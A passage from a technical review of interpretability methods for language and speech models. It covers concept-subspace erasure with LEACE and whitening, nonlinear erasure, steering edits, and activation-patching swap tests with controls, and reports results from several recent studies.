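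Purity and interference also depend on which concept's subspace is tested. Erasing LEACE's gender subspace raised the error rate for profession only slightly, from 25.3% to 26.5%, as one might expect from removing a single direction. Erasing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The two subspaces overlap, but testing only the gender subspace would have given little sign of it.

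### What whitening changes, and why classifier directions leak

In the table, LEACE almost exactly matches the covariance method on leakage and interference, and almost exactly matches discriminant analysis on retention and purity. This is because, as the earlier algebra showed, LEACE has the same writing directions as the covariance method and the same reading vectors as discriminant analysis.

With the profession subspace unchanged, whitening raised retention from 72.0% to 76.0% and purity from 0.8% to 26.6%. This is good evidence for using whitened reading vectors, although the covariance came from labelled texts instead of a generic background. The comparison doesn't test whether whitening helps PCA rank the right directions first.

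Removing the directions found by logistic regression or discriminant analysis leaves information about the concept behind, because these methods supply reading vectors, and removing a reading vector needn't remove the concept. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a concept S and an unrelated nuisance N are both normally distributed with variance 1, and the activation is (S + N, N). The best reading vector is (1, −1), which recovers S exactly. Removing that direction with an orthogonal projection leaves the sum of the two coordinates, S + 2N, and a classifier can still use that to guess the sign of S correctly about 65% of the time. Removing the writing direction, (1, 0), leaves only N.

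A common way to count a concept's dimensions is to train a classifier, remove its direction, train another, and continue until classifiers fail. In this construction the count is two, even though one direction is enough to read or erase S. The count would be one if the activation were (S, N). Because the count depends on the coordinates, Jin and colleagues reject it as a measure of a concept's dimension. They prove that this dependence disappears if every step, including the classifier's regularisation, uses a measure of distance that transforms consistently with the coordinates, such as one based on the exact covariance. Shrinking the covariance towards the identity matrix, which may be needed when the background is small, generally makes the count depend on the coordinates again.

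### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

The second model Naowarat and colleagues tested was HuBERT, which turns recorded speech into activations. They used activations from its eleventh layer for recordings of people reading aloud. The two concepts were the phone (the individual speech sound, with 39 classes) and the speaker. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers, then trained and tested the classifiers on 40 others.

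LEACE did best overall. Its phone subspace had 82.6% retention, compared with 87.8% for the full activation. Logistic regression had slightly higher retention, at 87.0%, but its leakage was 85.6%, compared with 29.6% for LEACE. Erasing either LEACE subspace barely affected the other concept. For example, erasing the speaker subspace raised the phone error rate from 12.2% with the full activation to 12.5%.

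Still, 29.6% leakage is well above the 7.8% expected from guessing. For speakers, LEACE retained only 48.9% out of a possible 79.9%, and its leakage was 54.4%, compared with 2.7% for guessing. The unwhitened covariance method retained only 18.0%, so whitening made a large difference to what could be read inside this subspace.

To find the cause of the speaker leakage, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same recordings that they used to train the classifiers. Leakage then fell to the level of guessing. The 40 original speakers evidently didn't vary in all the ways that the new ones did. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers helped, and so did keeping more directions:

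| Directions kept | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| Best possible | 80.0% | 2.7% | 92.1% | 12.2% |

HuBERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so 700 directions make up 91% of the space, and almost any subspace that large would contain much phonetic information. Random subspaces of each size would show how much of the fall in purity comes from size alone, but the experiment included them only at the smaller size. The interference figures are more informative. After 500 directions were removed, classifiers could still identify phones from the remaining 268 with an error rate of 17.1%.

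A subspace that contains speaker identity is harder to find than one that contains gender, because there are always speakers outside the data used to estimate it. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and the world's languages, where any estimate must also rely on a sample of the possible values.

### Leakage from an imprecise direction

A concept with only two values can also leak badly if the estimated direction is inaccurate. In the earlier artificial example, the concept shifts whitened activations by 5.5 standard deviations (θ = 30). With 200 pairs, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.58, so removing the estimated direction leaves 42% of the squared shift, and the two groups remain about 3.5 standard deviations apart. If the groups are equally common and normally distributed, a classifier with enough training texts would be right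 about 96% of the time, compared with 99.7% before the removal. If the direction were estimated from 1,000 pairs, the classifier would still be right about 83% of the time.

The concept occupies exactly one direction in this example, so high leakage doesn't by itself show that the model stores a concept in many places. Using more counterfactual pairs would be a better fix here than adding directions to the subspace.

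*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* reports leakage in a small sample of real activations. The experimenters fitted LEACE on 120 activations, trained a fresh classifier on 40 others and tested it on another 40. Removing one LEACE direction lowered two measures of linear readability to 0.66 and 0.73, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 after removing a random direction. Removing 20 classifier directions one after another gave 0.67 and 0.75, no better than LEACE.

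### Language subspaces from translated problems

*Beyond Accuracy* contains the closest test of PCA on counterfactual differences. It uses translated mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each problem, it subtracts the average activation over all translations from each translation's activation, scales the differences to unit length, and runs centred PCA without whitening. Centring probably removes little, since each problem's differences sum to zero before scaling.

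For comparison, they also built a subspace of at most ten directions from the average activation for each language.

Both subspaces came from 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and their machine translations. The test used MGSM, a set of 250 school problems with professional translations, and measured capture, the average share of a translation difference's squared length that lies within the subspace. With ten directions, capture was lowest in the middle layers, between 51 and 67% of the way through each model. At those layers, PCA captured 29.6 to 46.2%, depending on the model, and the language averages captured 24.0 to 44.8%.

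Capture rose with the number of directions in the earlier comparison of 10 with 100, but the random subspace used there is an easy baseline to beat. Ordinary PCA on all the activations is a harder baseline. It finds the directions of greatest variance without using language labels or matched translations. At the weakest layers on MGSM, it captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM. In both models, the language averages captured less than ordinary PCA, and PCA on the differences captured only three to five percentage points more.

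Much of the capture therefore came from directions in which activations vary widely anyway. Whitening is meant to discount these directions, so repeating the comparison with whitened differences would be a useful test of the full method.

### Frozen and retrained classifiers

The experimenters next removed each subspace from the MGSM activations and checked whether linear classifiers could still identify which of the eleven languages a problem was written in. They kept all translations of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. A frozen classifier was trained on the original activations and tested on the edited ones, while a retrained classifier was both trained and tested on edited activations. The table gives the frozen classifier's accuracy after ten directions were removed at one layer of each model.

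| Subspace removed | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 44.1% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 49.4% |
| Language averages | 35.7% | 24.3% | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Ordinary PCA on activations | 36.4% | 18.6% | 99.2% | 29.1% |
| Random directions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 9%. The retrained classifier, by contrast, scored above 99.7% in every condition, even after the removal of 100 directions.

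A frozen classifier and a retrained one can give different results after the same change to the activations. Suppose English texts have the activation (14, 1) and French texts have (6, −1). A classifier adds the two numbers and labels a text English if the sum is above 10. The sums are 15 and 5, so it labels every text correctly. Setting the first number to zero changes the sums to 1 and −1, and the frozen classifier now labels every text French. A retrained classifier learns to use the second number with a threshold of zero and labels every text correctly.

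The frozen classifier failed here partly because the edit moved every activation by a large amount. Setting the first number to its average of 10 instead of zero would have given sums of 11 and 9, which the frozen classifier would still have classified correctly. The edit in *Beyond Accuracy* also subtracts the component within the subspace without adding its average back, so some of the drop in frozen accuracy may have the same cause. This could help explain why removing the ordinary PCA directions did as much damage as removing the language subspaces in three of the four models.

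A frozen classifier measures only how much its own weights depended on the removed directions. Measuring leakage requires retraining the classifier after removing those directions.

Removing all ten directions along which the language averages differ makes the averages equal on the MATH problems used to estimate them, so by the theorem in *LEACE*, no linear classifier could beat guessing on those activations. The classifiers still succeeded on MGSM, so the languages must differ there along somewhat different directions. As with HuBERT's speakers, the estimate didn't generalize to new data. The experiment can't show how much would have leaked after removing a subspace estimated on MGSM itself.

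### Accuracy and the requested language

The experimenters removed the language component to try to improve mathematical reasoning. Earlier researchers had suggested weakening this component in a model's middle layers, so that language interferes less with the reasoning, and strengthening it in the upper layers, so that the model still answers in the right language. The experimenters tried 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B, varying the subspace, its size, the edit's strength and the method of removal. They recorded how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the problem, and how often it was both.

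| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Language averages, ten directions | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Language averages, one direction | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Of the 37 versions of the edit, the one with ten directions led the model to answer the most problems correctly, but often in another language. Twelve versions raised accuracy, and only three raised the joint score. The best of those three raised it by 1.6 points, but the experimenters chose that version using the same problems they scored it on, so the gain needs confirming on new problems.

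Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any edit to the activations. When the worked examples and answer cue were in Chinese but each problem stayed in its own language, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The higher accuracy after an edit may therefore come from the change of language. Answer length may also contribute, because the runs with edited activations stopped after 512 tokens, and 79% of the unedited answers in Telugu reached that limit. Answers in English or Chinese would probably need fewer tokens and be more likely to finish.

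### Features that go along with the concept

Even a perfectly estimated subspace can fail a leakage test. Guerner and colleagues imagine a model whose activations have one axis for a verb's number (singular or plural) and another for which verb it is. The model writes "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" the other 30%. After the number axis is erased, the number can still be read from the verb axis, since "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. All 0.88 bits of information about number therefore remain, and removing them requires erasing the verb axis too.

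Guerner and colleagues break this link by recombining activations. They take the part outside the subspace from one activation, add the part inside the subspace from another chosen at random, and compute the model's probabilities for the next word. Repeating this with many inside parts shows how much the outside part influences the concept on its own. Keeping the inside part fixed and varying the outside part shows how much the inside part determines.

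Guerner and colleagues applied this test to LEACE subspaces for grammatical number in English verbs, grammatical gender in French adjectives, and opinions about the food, service, noise and ambience in restaurant reviews. On average, removing the subspace eliminated 64% of the information about the concept, and keeping only the subspace preserved 50%. For the restaurant concepts, an ordinary measure that left the correlations in place usually showed much less erasure, so some of the information that seemed to remain must have come from features that merely correlate with the opinion. They couldn't determine whether the remaining shortfall arose because correlations had distorted the LEACE subspaces or because the models encode the concepts nonlinearly.

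A simpler control is to train and test the leakage classifiers on new counterfactual pairs. Each subject then appears in one polite text and one curt text, so the subject alone can't reveal which text is polite. If leakage is higher when the researcher repeats the test on ordinary letters, part of the leakage there probably comes from subject matter. This control doesn't help with a nuisance that changes within the pairs, such as length.

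Correlations can also hide leakage, because polite and curt texts can have equal means overall but different means within business letters. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by training separate concept classifiers within each class of the main task. Low leakage over the whole dataset did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

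### Nonlinear traces

All the results from BERT, HuBERT and the translated problems come from linear classifiers, which can miss a concept that is present. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every curt text and either 2 or −2, equally often, for polite ones. Both groups average 0, so no linear classifier can do better than guessing, as measured by the convex losses in LEACE's theorem. LEACE would therefore leave the coordinate unchanged, even though squaring it separates the groups perfectly. Uncentred PCA could still find this coordinate, because the differences within pairs would be 2 or −2 and their squares don't cancel.

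Jin and colleagues distinguish several claims a researcher might make after erasing a concept: that the classes have equal means, that one trained classifier failed, that every linear classifier must fail, or that the activations are statistically independent of the concept. Independence is the strongest claim, and the failure of a few classifiers can't prove it.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to compress each activation into a code of 512 numbers that is meant to be independent of the concept label. They train a second network to reconstruct the activation from both the code and the label, so the code doesn't need to contain the concept. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the label, including nonlinear dependence.

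For biographies encoded with BERT, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, close to the 54% from always guessing the more common gender. They could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy. Three other types of classifier predicted gender with 54 to 57% accuracy.

A more sensitive test found remaining traces in a different dataset, of tweets labelled by race using dialect as a proxy. Simai and colleagues tested whether the code was independent of the label, using 20 separate samples at each of several sizes. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test always detected dependence in the original activations but never in the code. With 5,000, it detected dependence in the code in 13 of the 20 samples in one version of the task and 10 in the other. How completely a concept seems to have been removed therefore depends partly on the sample size.

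Nonlinear erasure also can't avoid the problem of correlated features. When Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics, the topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Any method that fully preserves the topic must leave at least that much information about toxicity. In a simulation, they strengthened the link between the concept and one of three other coordinates. The code hid the concept throughout, but it lost more and more of the linked coordinate, while the two unrelated ones remained almost perfectly recoverable.

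## Editing through the subspace and testing whether the model uses it

To find out whether the model uses the information about politeness that classifiers can detect in its activations, a researcher has to change the concept coordinates while the model runs and see what happens to the output. She can also use these edits to control the model's behaviour.

### The edits as formulas

The projection P = EEᵀΣ⁻¹ and the concept coordinates z = EᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) are the same as before. Subtracting the part of the activation that the coordinates describe leaves the remainder:

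h⊥ = h − Ez

Each edit below changes z and keeps h⊥.

| Edit | New activation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by γ | h + Eγ | z + γ |
| Erase | (I − P)(h − μ) + μ | 0 |
| Swap in the coordinates of another input, B | h + E(z_B − z) | z_B |
| Apply a learned map g | h⊥ + E g(z) | g(z) |

Shifting, erasing and swapping are special cases of the learned map. The coordinates take exactly the intended values because EᵀΣ⁻¹E is the identity matrix.

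In the business example, a letter with activation (2, 1) has coordinate 0, so it has average politeness for a letter that businesslike. A second letter with activation (0, 1) has coordinate √2, so it is more polite than average for its amount of business. Swapping the second letter's coordinate into the first gives (2, 2). A swap that used orthogonal projection onto the direction (0, 1) would copy the second number instead, which is 1 in both letters, so nothing would change. The two kinds of swap agree for a perfectly matched pair, because the pair's difference lies inside the subspace and any projection onto the subspace leaves it unchanged.

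### Training a map inside the subspace

Sood proposes learning g from examples of the desired behaviour while keeping E and the remainder fixed, which leaves few numbers to learn. With five directions, a linear g has 30 adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted linear map on 4,096-number activations has almost 17 million. A learned map can also change some texts more than others, which a shift can't. For example, with one direction, g(z) = max(z, 1) raises every text below one standard deviation to that level and leaves politer texts unchanged.

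Sood argues that everything outside the concept then stays unchanged. That is true of h⊥ at the edited layer and token position, but not of what the model computes afterwards. For a later component with reading vector β, the score changes by

βᵀE(g(z) − z)

This is zero for every edit only if β is perpendicular to all the columns of E. In the business example, E points along (0, 1), so the edit doesn't change the output of a component that measures business from the first number alone, but a component that adds the two numbers would give a politer letter a higher business score.

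Many models also rescale each activation to a standard size before a component uses it. If an edit turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), the length falls from 5 to 3, so after rescaling to length 1, the first number is 1 instead of 0.6, even though the edit didn't change it. This effect is much smaller when the edit is small relative to the activation's length. Some of the later changes an edit causes are desirable, since a model should reply differently to a politer letter. Others are side effects, like the answers in the wrong language after the language edits described earlier.

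Sood also describes an adapter, a small trainable module inserted into the model, that reads the activation with Eᵀ instead of EᵀΣ⁻¹. If E comes from plain PCA, the two are the same apart from a constant. With whitening they differ:

Eᵀ(h − μ) = EᵀE z + Eᵀ(h⊥ − μ)

The matrix EᵀE mixes and rescales the coordinates, which a trainable g can learn to undo, but g can't undo the second term, which comes from the remainder. In the business example, the letters (0, 1) and (2, 2) both have a coordinate of √2, but Eᵀ gives 0.71 for the first and 1.41 for the second. The adapter would therefore treat the businesslike letter as twice as polite. Its edit would still leave h⊥ unchanged, but the size of the edit would depend on how businesslike the letter was. Using EᵀΣ⁻¹ in the adapter as well removes this dependence.

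### Ordinary steering as a special case of LEACE

A simpler and more common way to erase a concept is to scale the mean difference to a unit vector s and subtract the activation's component along it:

h − s(sᵀh)

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is the same edit as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and their covariance is the identity matrix. The covariance of real activations is far from the identity, so the simple edit changes the activations more than necessary.

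They derive a matching formula for reversing a concept, which subtracts the projection twice:

h − 2P(h − μ)

This formula is the learned map with g(z) = −z. If a letter has activation (2, 3), its second number is 2 above the average for its amount of business. The formula changes the activation to (2, −1), which puts the second number 2 below that average. Without whitening, the same reversal gives (2, −3), which puts it 4 below.

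The reversal applies to every text, so it makes curt letters polite and polite letters curt. Gaintseva and colleagues derive a more general method for changes in one direction only. In their experiments with language models and image generators, both methods switched concepts more reliably than ordinary steering, with fewer side effects. This is some evidence for taking the covariance into account when editing, although they didn't find their directions by PCA on pairs. These edits also take little compute. They are affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so an engineer can often build them into the model's existing weights, which isn't possible for a nonlinear g.

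### Setting a graded concept to a chosen value

Politeness comes in degrees, and a researcher may want to set it to a particular level. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) does this for a grammatical preference. Some English verbs favour the pattern "gave her a book" and others favour "gave a book to her". Language models tend to repeat the pattern they have just read, and the verb used in it affects how strong this tendency is.

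The experimenters took activations from LLaMA-2 13B in contexts that repeated one verb in one pattern and averaged them into 2,200 steering vectors for 22 verbs. Adding these vectors to the model's activations on new sentences shifted its preference towards the pattern from layer 15 onwards. To edit the vectors, they ran PCA, kept 50 components, scaled each to variance 1 and fitted a regression that predicted the verb's preference. They then moved each vector the shortest distance needed for the regression to give the desired prediction and undid the scaling.

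Zhou and colleagues worked from labelled vectors instead of counterfactual pairs, but their method amounts to whitening. If b holds the regression coefficients and Λ the variances of the components, the reading vector is Λ^(-1/2)b. An edit that uses all 50 components moves along Λ^(1/2)b, which is the covariance times the reading vector. Reversing each verb's preference reversed the relationship between preference and the model's output, and giving every verb the same extreme preference removed the differences between verbs. These results show that edits through whitened coordinates can have graded effects.

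The vectors also encoded how unexpected the verb was in its pattern. Editing that quantity changed the output as a theory of learning from errors predicts. But the unedited vectors did not produce the behaviour that such a signal should cause. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to a direction, but does not show that it normally does.

### A swap test with controls

To test whether the model normally uses the subspace, swapping coordinates between two real inputs is better than applying a large shift, because the model itself produced the new coordinates. The researcher needs partner inputs that were not used to estimate the subspace, and an output that should depend on the concept. For politeness, the output could be whether the model begins its reply to a letter with "Certainly" or "Fine".

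1. Run the model on both letters and store their activations at the chosen layer and position.
2. Run it again on the curt letter, swap in the polite letter's concept coordinates, and let the model continue.
3. Repeat the run with the polite letter's whole activation at that point. This is the positive control.
4. Repeat it with a random subspace that has the same number of directions. This is the negative control.

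| Whole-state swap | Subspace swap | Random swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes it | No effect | The model uses information in the subspace here |
| Changes the output | No effect | No effect | It uses other information, or the subspace is inaccurate |
| No effect | No effect | No effect | The model doesn't use the difference at this point |
| No effect | Changes it | No effect | The edit activates something that is normally inactive |
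| Changes the output | Changes it | Changes it | Almost any edit of this size changes the output |

A random subspace is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, 73 random directions contain on average 1.8% of a difference vector's squared length, so swapping them hardly changes the activation. A subspace for an unrelated concept, or one made of high-variance directions, is a stronger control. Swapping everything outside the concept subspace is also informative.

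Fabien, in a post written at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, measures the result as a share of the possible change. One pair of texts is "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", and the output is the probability of "pink". If p is that probability, the success rate for swapping the "her" value into the "his" text is

(p after the swap − p for "his") / (p for "her" − p for "his")

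If the probabilities were 0.20 for "her", 0.04 for "his" and 0.16 after the swap, the success rate would be 75%. Fabien points out that this measure doesn't penalise a direction for carrying more than the concept, so a subspace containing the whole activation would score 100%. Swaps on unrelated concepts can reveal this extra information. Swaps on texts unlike those used to find the direction show whether it generalises, and the post included some texts in French for this purpose.

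### Swapping the task that a prompt demonstrates

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test. The concept in this study is the relation that the examples in a prompt share. For instance, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, a language model will usually give its capital. The study used 34 relations, with 12 examples per prompt. The experimenters corrupted some prompts, for example by shuffling the answers, and then copied activations from the run on the intact prompt into the run on the corrupted one. They copied the activations at the last token in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

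| Part copied | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace (73 directions) | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else (4,023 directions) | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The model's accuracy on the intact prompts was 66.0%. The selected subspace had 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the run. In another test, the researchers copied activations from a prompt that demonstrated a different relation. The model switched to that relation in 58.8% of cases with the concept subspace, 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task, 2.5% with no edit and 2.3% with a random subspace.

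*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) warns that swapping one site at a time often reveals little about interactions between sites. The same caution applies to two parts of one activation. Here, copying only the concept subspace from the intact prompt adds 20.5 points, copying only the rest adds none, and copying both adds 25.5, so the extra 5 points appear only when both parts are copied together.

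Tang and colleagues used SVD to find the subspace, rather than whitened PCA on counterfactual pairs. They took activations from intact prompts and matched each with the unembedding vector for the first token of the correct answer. They then computed the covariance between the activations and these vectors, applied SVD to it, and kept enough directions to account for 98% of the squared singular values. In some experiments they applied SVD to differences between activations instead.

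Because the estimate uses the answers' own vectors and layer 30 is close to the output, the subspace may carry the answer in addition to the relation, or instead of it. Copying "Paris" would restore accuracy just as well as copying "name the capital". The coordinates clustered by relation and not by prompt format, but capitals also resemble one another as answers, which could produce the same clusters. Copying coordinates from a prompt about a different country would separate the two explanations. The model should name the original country's capital if the coordinates carry the relation, and the other country's capital if they carry the answer.

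The 0% for the complement also doesn't mean that it is empty. Tang and colleagues took prompts without examples and added either the concept part or the complement part of the change that examples would have caused. When the change came from 12 examples, the concept part gave about 66% accuracy and the complement gave 58%, compared with 75% for the full model.

The main result held in Qwen2.5-7B, where 45 of 3,584 directions restored 83.7% of the gap and copying the complement lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%. The result was weaker for the choice between translating into French and translating into Spanish, where 92 directions restored 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation.

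### Present, readable and used

A model can contain a concept that is hard to read from its activations, and it can also fail to use one that is easy to read. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) gives an example of each.

The first experiment used arithmetic word problems, each with ten versions that differed only in the last digit of one number. Once the average activation for the ten versions was subtracted, a classifier could identify the digit from the activation at the prompt's last token, even for kinds of problem that were not in its training data. Its accuracy averaged 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and was higher in a fourth. Guessing would give 0.10. A classifier given only one prompt at a time never exceeded 0.52, even with about 45,000 training questions.

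The digit was present in the activation, but other differences between the questions were much larger along the same directions. Whitening didn't solve the problem. One decoder combined each digit's average activation, taken from the matched versions, with a regularised covariance from other prompts, which is close to how the whitened recipe obtains its reading vectors. Its accuracy on single prompts was only 0.12 to 0.26. New kinds of question moved the activations in directions along which the training questions had not varied, so the covariance couldn't discount them. A researcher who wants to score individual letters should therefore test the score on individual letters, because a score that works on held-out pairs may still fail on single letters.

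The second experiment used prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Qwen2.5-7B has to identify the country but never writes its name. Shalev Merin estimated a subspace of 24 directions from the average activations for 25 countries, then swapped the activations' components in that subspace between prompts about cities in different countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model answered with the other country's capital.

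| Swap | At the city's last token | At the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Country subspace | 79% | 0% |
| Random subspace | 0% | 0% |

From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from the activation at the prompt's last token with 92 to 100% accuracy. But swapping that whole activation had no effect in the layers tested, so the model wasn't using the information there. A researcher who looked only at the last token might have concluded that the model represents the country but ignores it, when it actually uses the country at an earlier position.

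### Removing copied inputs

A swap can also succeed because the subspace contains a copy of something in the prompt. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B two-step problems whose first step was to add or subtract two digits to get b. In 30% of pairs, swapping b's subspace at the second digit changed the value of b that the model later wrote. This looks like evidence that the model had already computed b by then.

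However, b depends on the digit, so the subspace for b overlapped with the directions that encode the digit. After those directions were projected out, the swap worked in only 2% of pairs, while swapping only the digit's directions worked in 96%. Most of the original effect therefore came from giving the model a different digit to calculate with.

The politeness subspace could contain a copied question mark in the same way. To check, a researcher can estimate the punctuation directions from pairs that differ only in punctuation, project them out of the politeness subspace and repeat the swap. If the effect disappears, the projection may have removed too much of the subspace. In one of Shalev Merin's tests, only 35 to 54% of the subspace for b remained, and control experiments had shown that this kind of swap reliably detects a used value only when at least 55% remains. A negative result therefore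 needs a positive control of similar strength, at a similar distance from the output.

### The subspace-patching illusion

A swap is a form of activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a subspace can change the output by activating a dormant pathway.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for polite texts and −1 for curt ones, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 for every text, but changing it would change the output. Replacing the curt text's value along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with the polite text's value turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, a value neither text produces. Replacing the whole activation instead gives (1, 0), and the output stays the same.

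Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping along it has the desired effect on the output. With it, they found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The hidden activations of a feed-forward layer have many directions that don't affect its output, so the illusion can easily arise there. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less likely in the residual stream, where they found a direction for name order that passed further checks.

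One reply came from the developers of DAS, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). It argues that the test for an illusion can reject a correct direction. The test keeps only the part of a direction that the next layer can read, and treats the direction as illusory if swapping along that part has a much smaller effect than swapping along the whole direction.

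They applied the test to a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so Makelov and colleagues regard (0, 0, 1) as a genuine direction. Swapping along it from input 5 into input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part raises the output only to 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test.

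Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Swaps in the feed-forward layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regarded the remaining effects as facts about how networks arrange information, and rejected the word "illusion".

Comparing outputs or looking for unusual activations can't distinguish the suspect direction from the genuine one in the toy network. Swapping along either direction changes the output to 5, as a whole-state swap does, and produces an activation that no input can produce: (3, 2, 1) for the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 5) for the genuine one. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem here because every difference is a multiple of (1, 0, 1), and swapping along that direction gives (5, 0, 5), the network's ordinary activation for an input of 5.

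### How the choice of subspace affects the swap

Writing directions are weighted sums of difference vectors, so they can't point along a direction in which the pairs never differ. This partly protects the pair method against dormant directions, whereas a direction trained on the output has no such protection. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its swaps on similar grounds. It selects subspaces for being nearly independent of one another, not for their effect on the output, and tests them in the residual stream.

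Whitening without a ridge weakens the protection a little, because it can magnify an accidental difference along a dormant direction.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one kind of pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarises two results. Grant and colleagues showed that several kinds of intervention commonly produce activations unlike the model's ordinary ones, and analysed when this is harmless, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map from activations to an algorithm's variables can match any network to any algorithm. Using a small linear subspace, fixed before the swaps begin, leaves much less room for such false matches.

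Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined why learned subspaces often have a larger effect than the whole activation. They measured the output by the log odds between two answers, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let w be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the activation, and δ the difference between the two activations. For small changes, the effects of the part inside the subspace and the part outside it add up:

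wᵀPδ + wᵀ(I − P)δ = wᵀδ

They prove this for orthogonal parts, and the same sum holds for an oblique projection. If the whole activation changes the log odds by 1 and the subspace changes them by 3, the rest must change them by −2. The larger effect doesn't mean the subspace isolates the concept better.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews, trained to make the other answer as likely as possible, had three times the effect of replacing the whole activation just before the output. Across fourteen models, training DAS instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. Fabien's experience also shows the risk of training on the output. A gender direction trained for successful swaps worked much worse on web text whose names and pronouns had been changed automatically, while the mean difference and LEACE still worked reasonably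 well.

Tanyel and Ayvaz classify PCA and the mean difference as methods that ignore the effect on the output, so neither favours directions with an excess. An excess can still occur by chance, so a researcher should report the effect of the whole-state swap alongside that of the subspace swap. Sood's learned map needs the same check because, even if E comes only from the pairs, training g to produce a behaviour can push the concept coordinates far beyond the values found in real texts.
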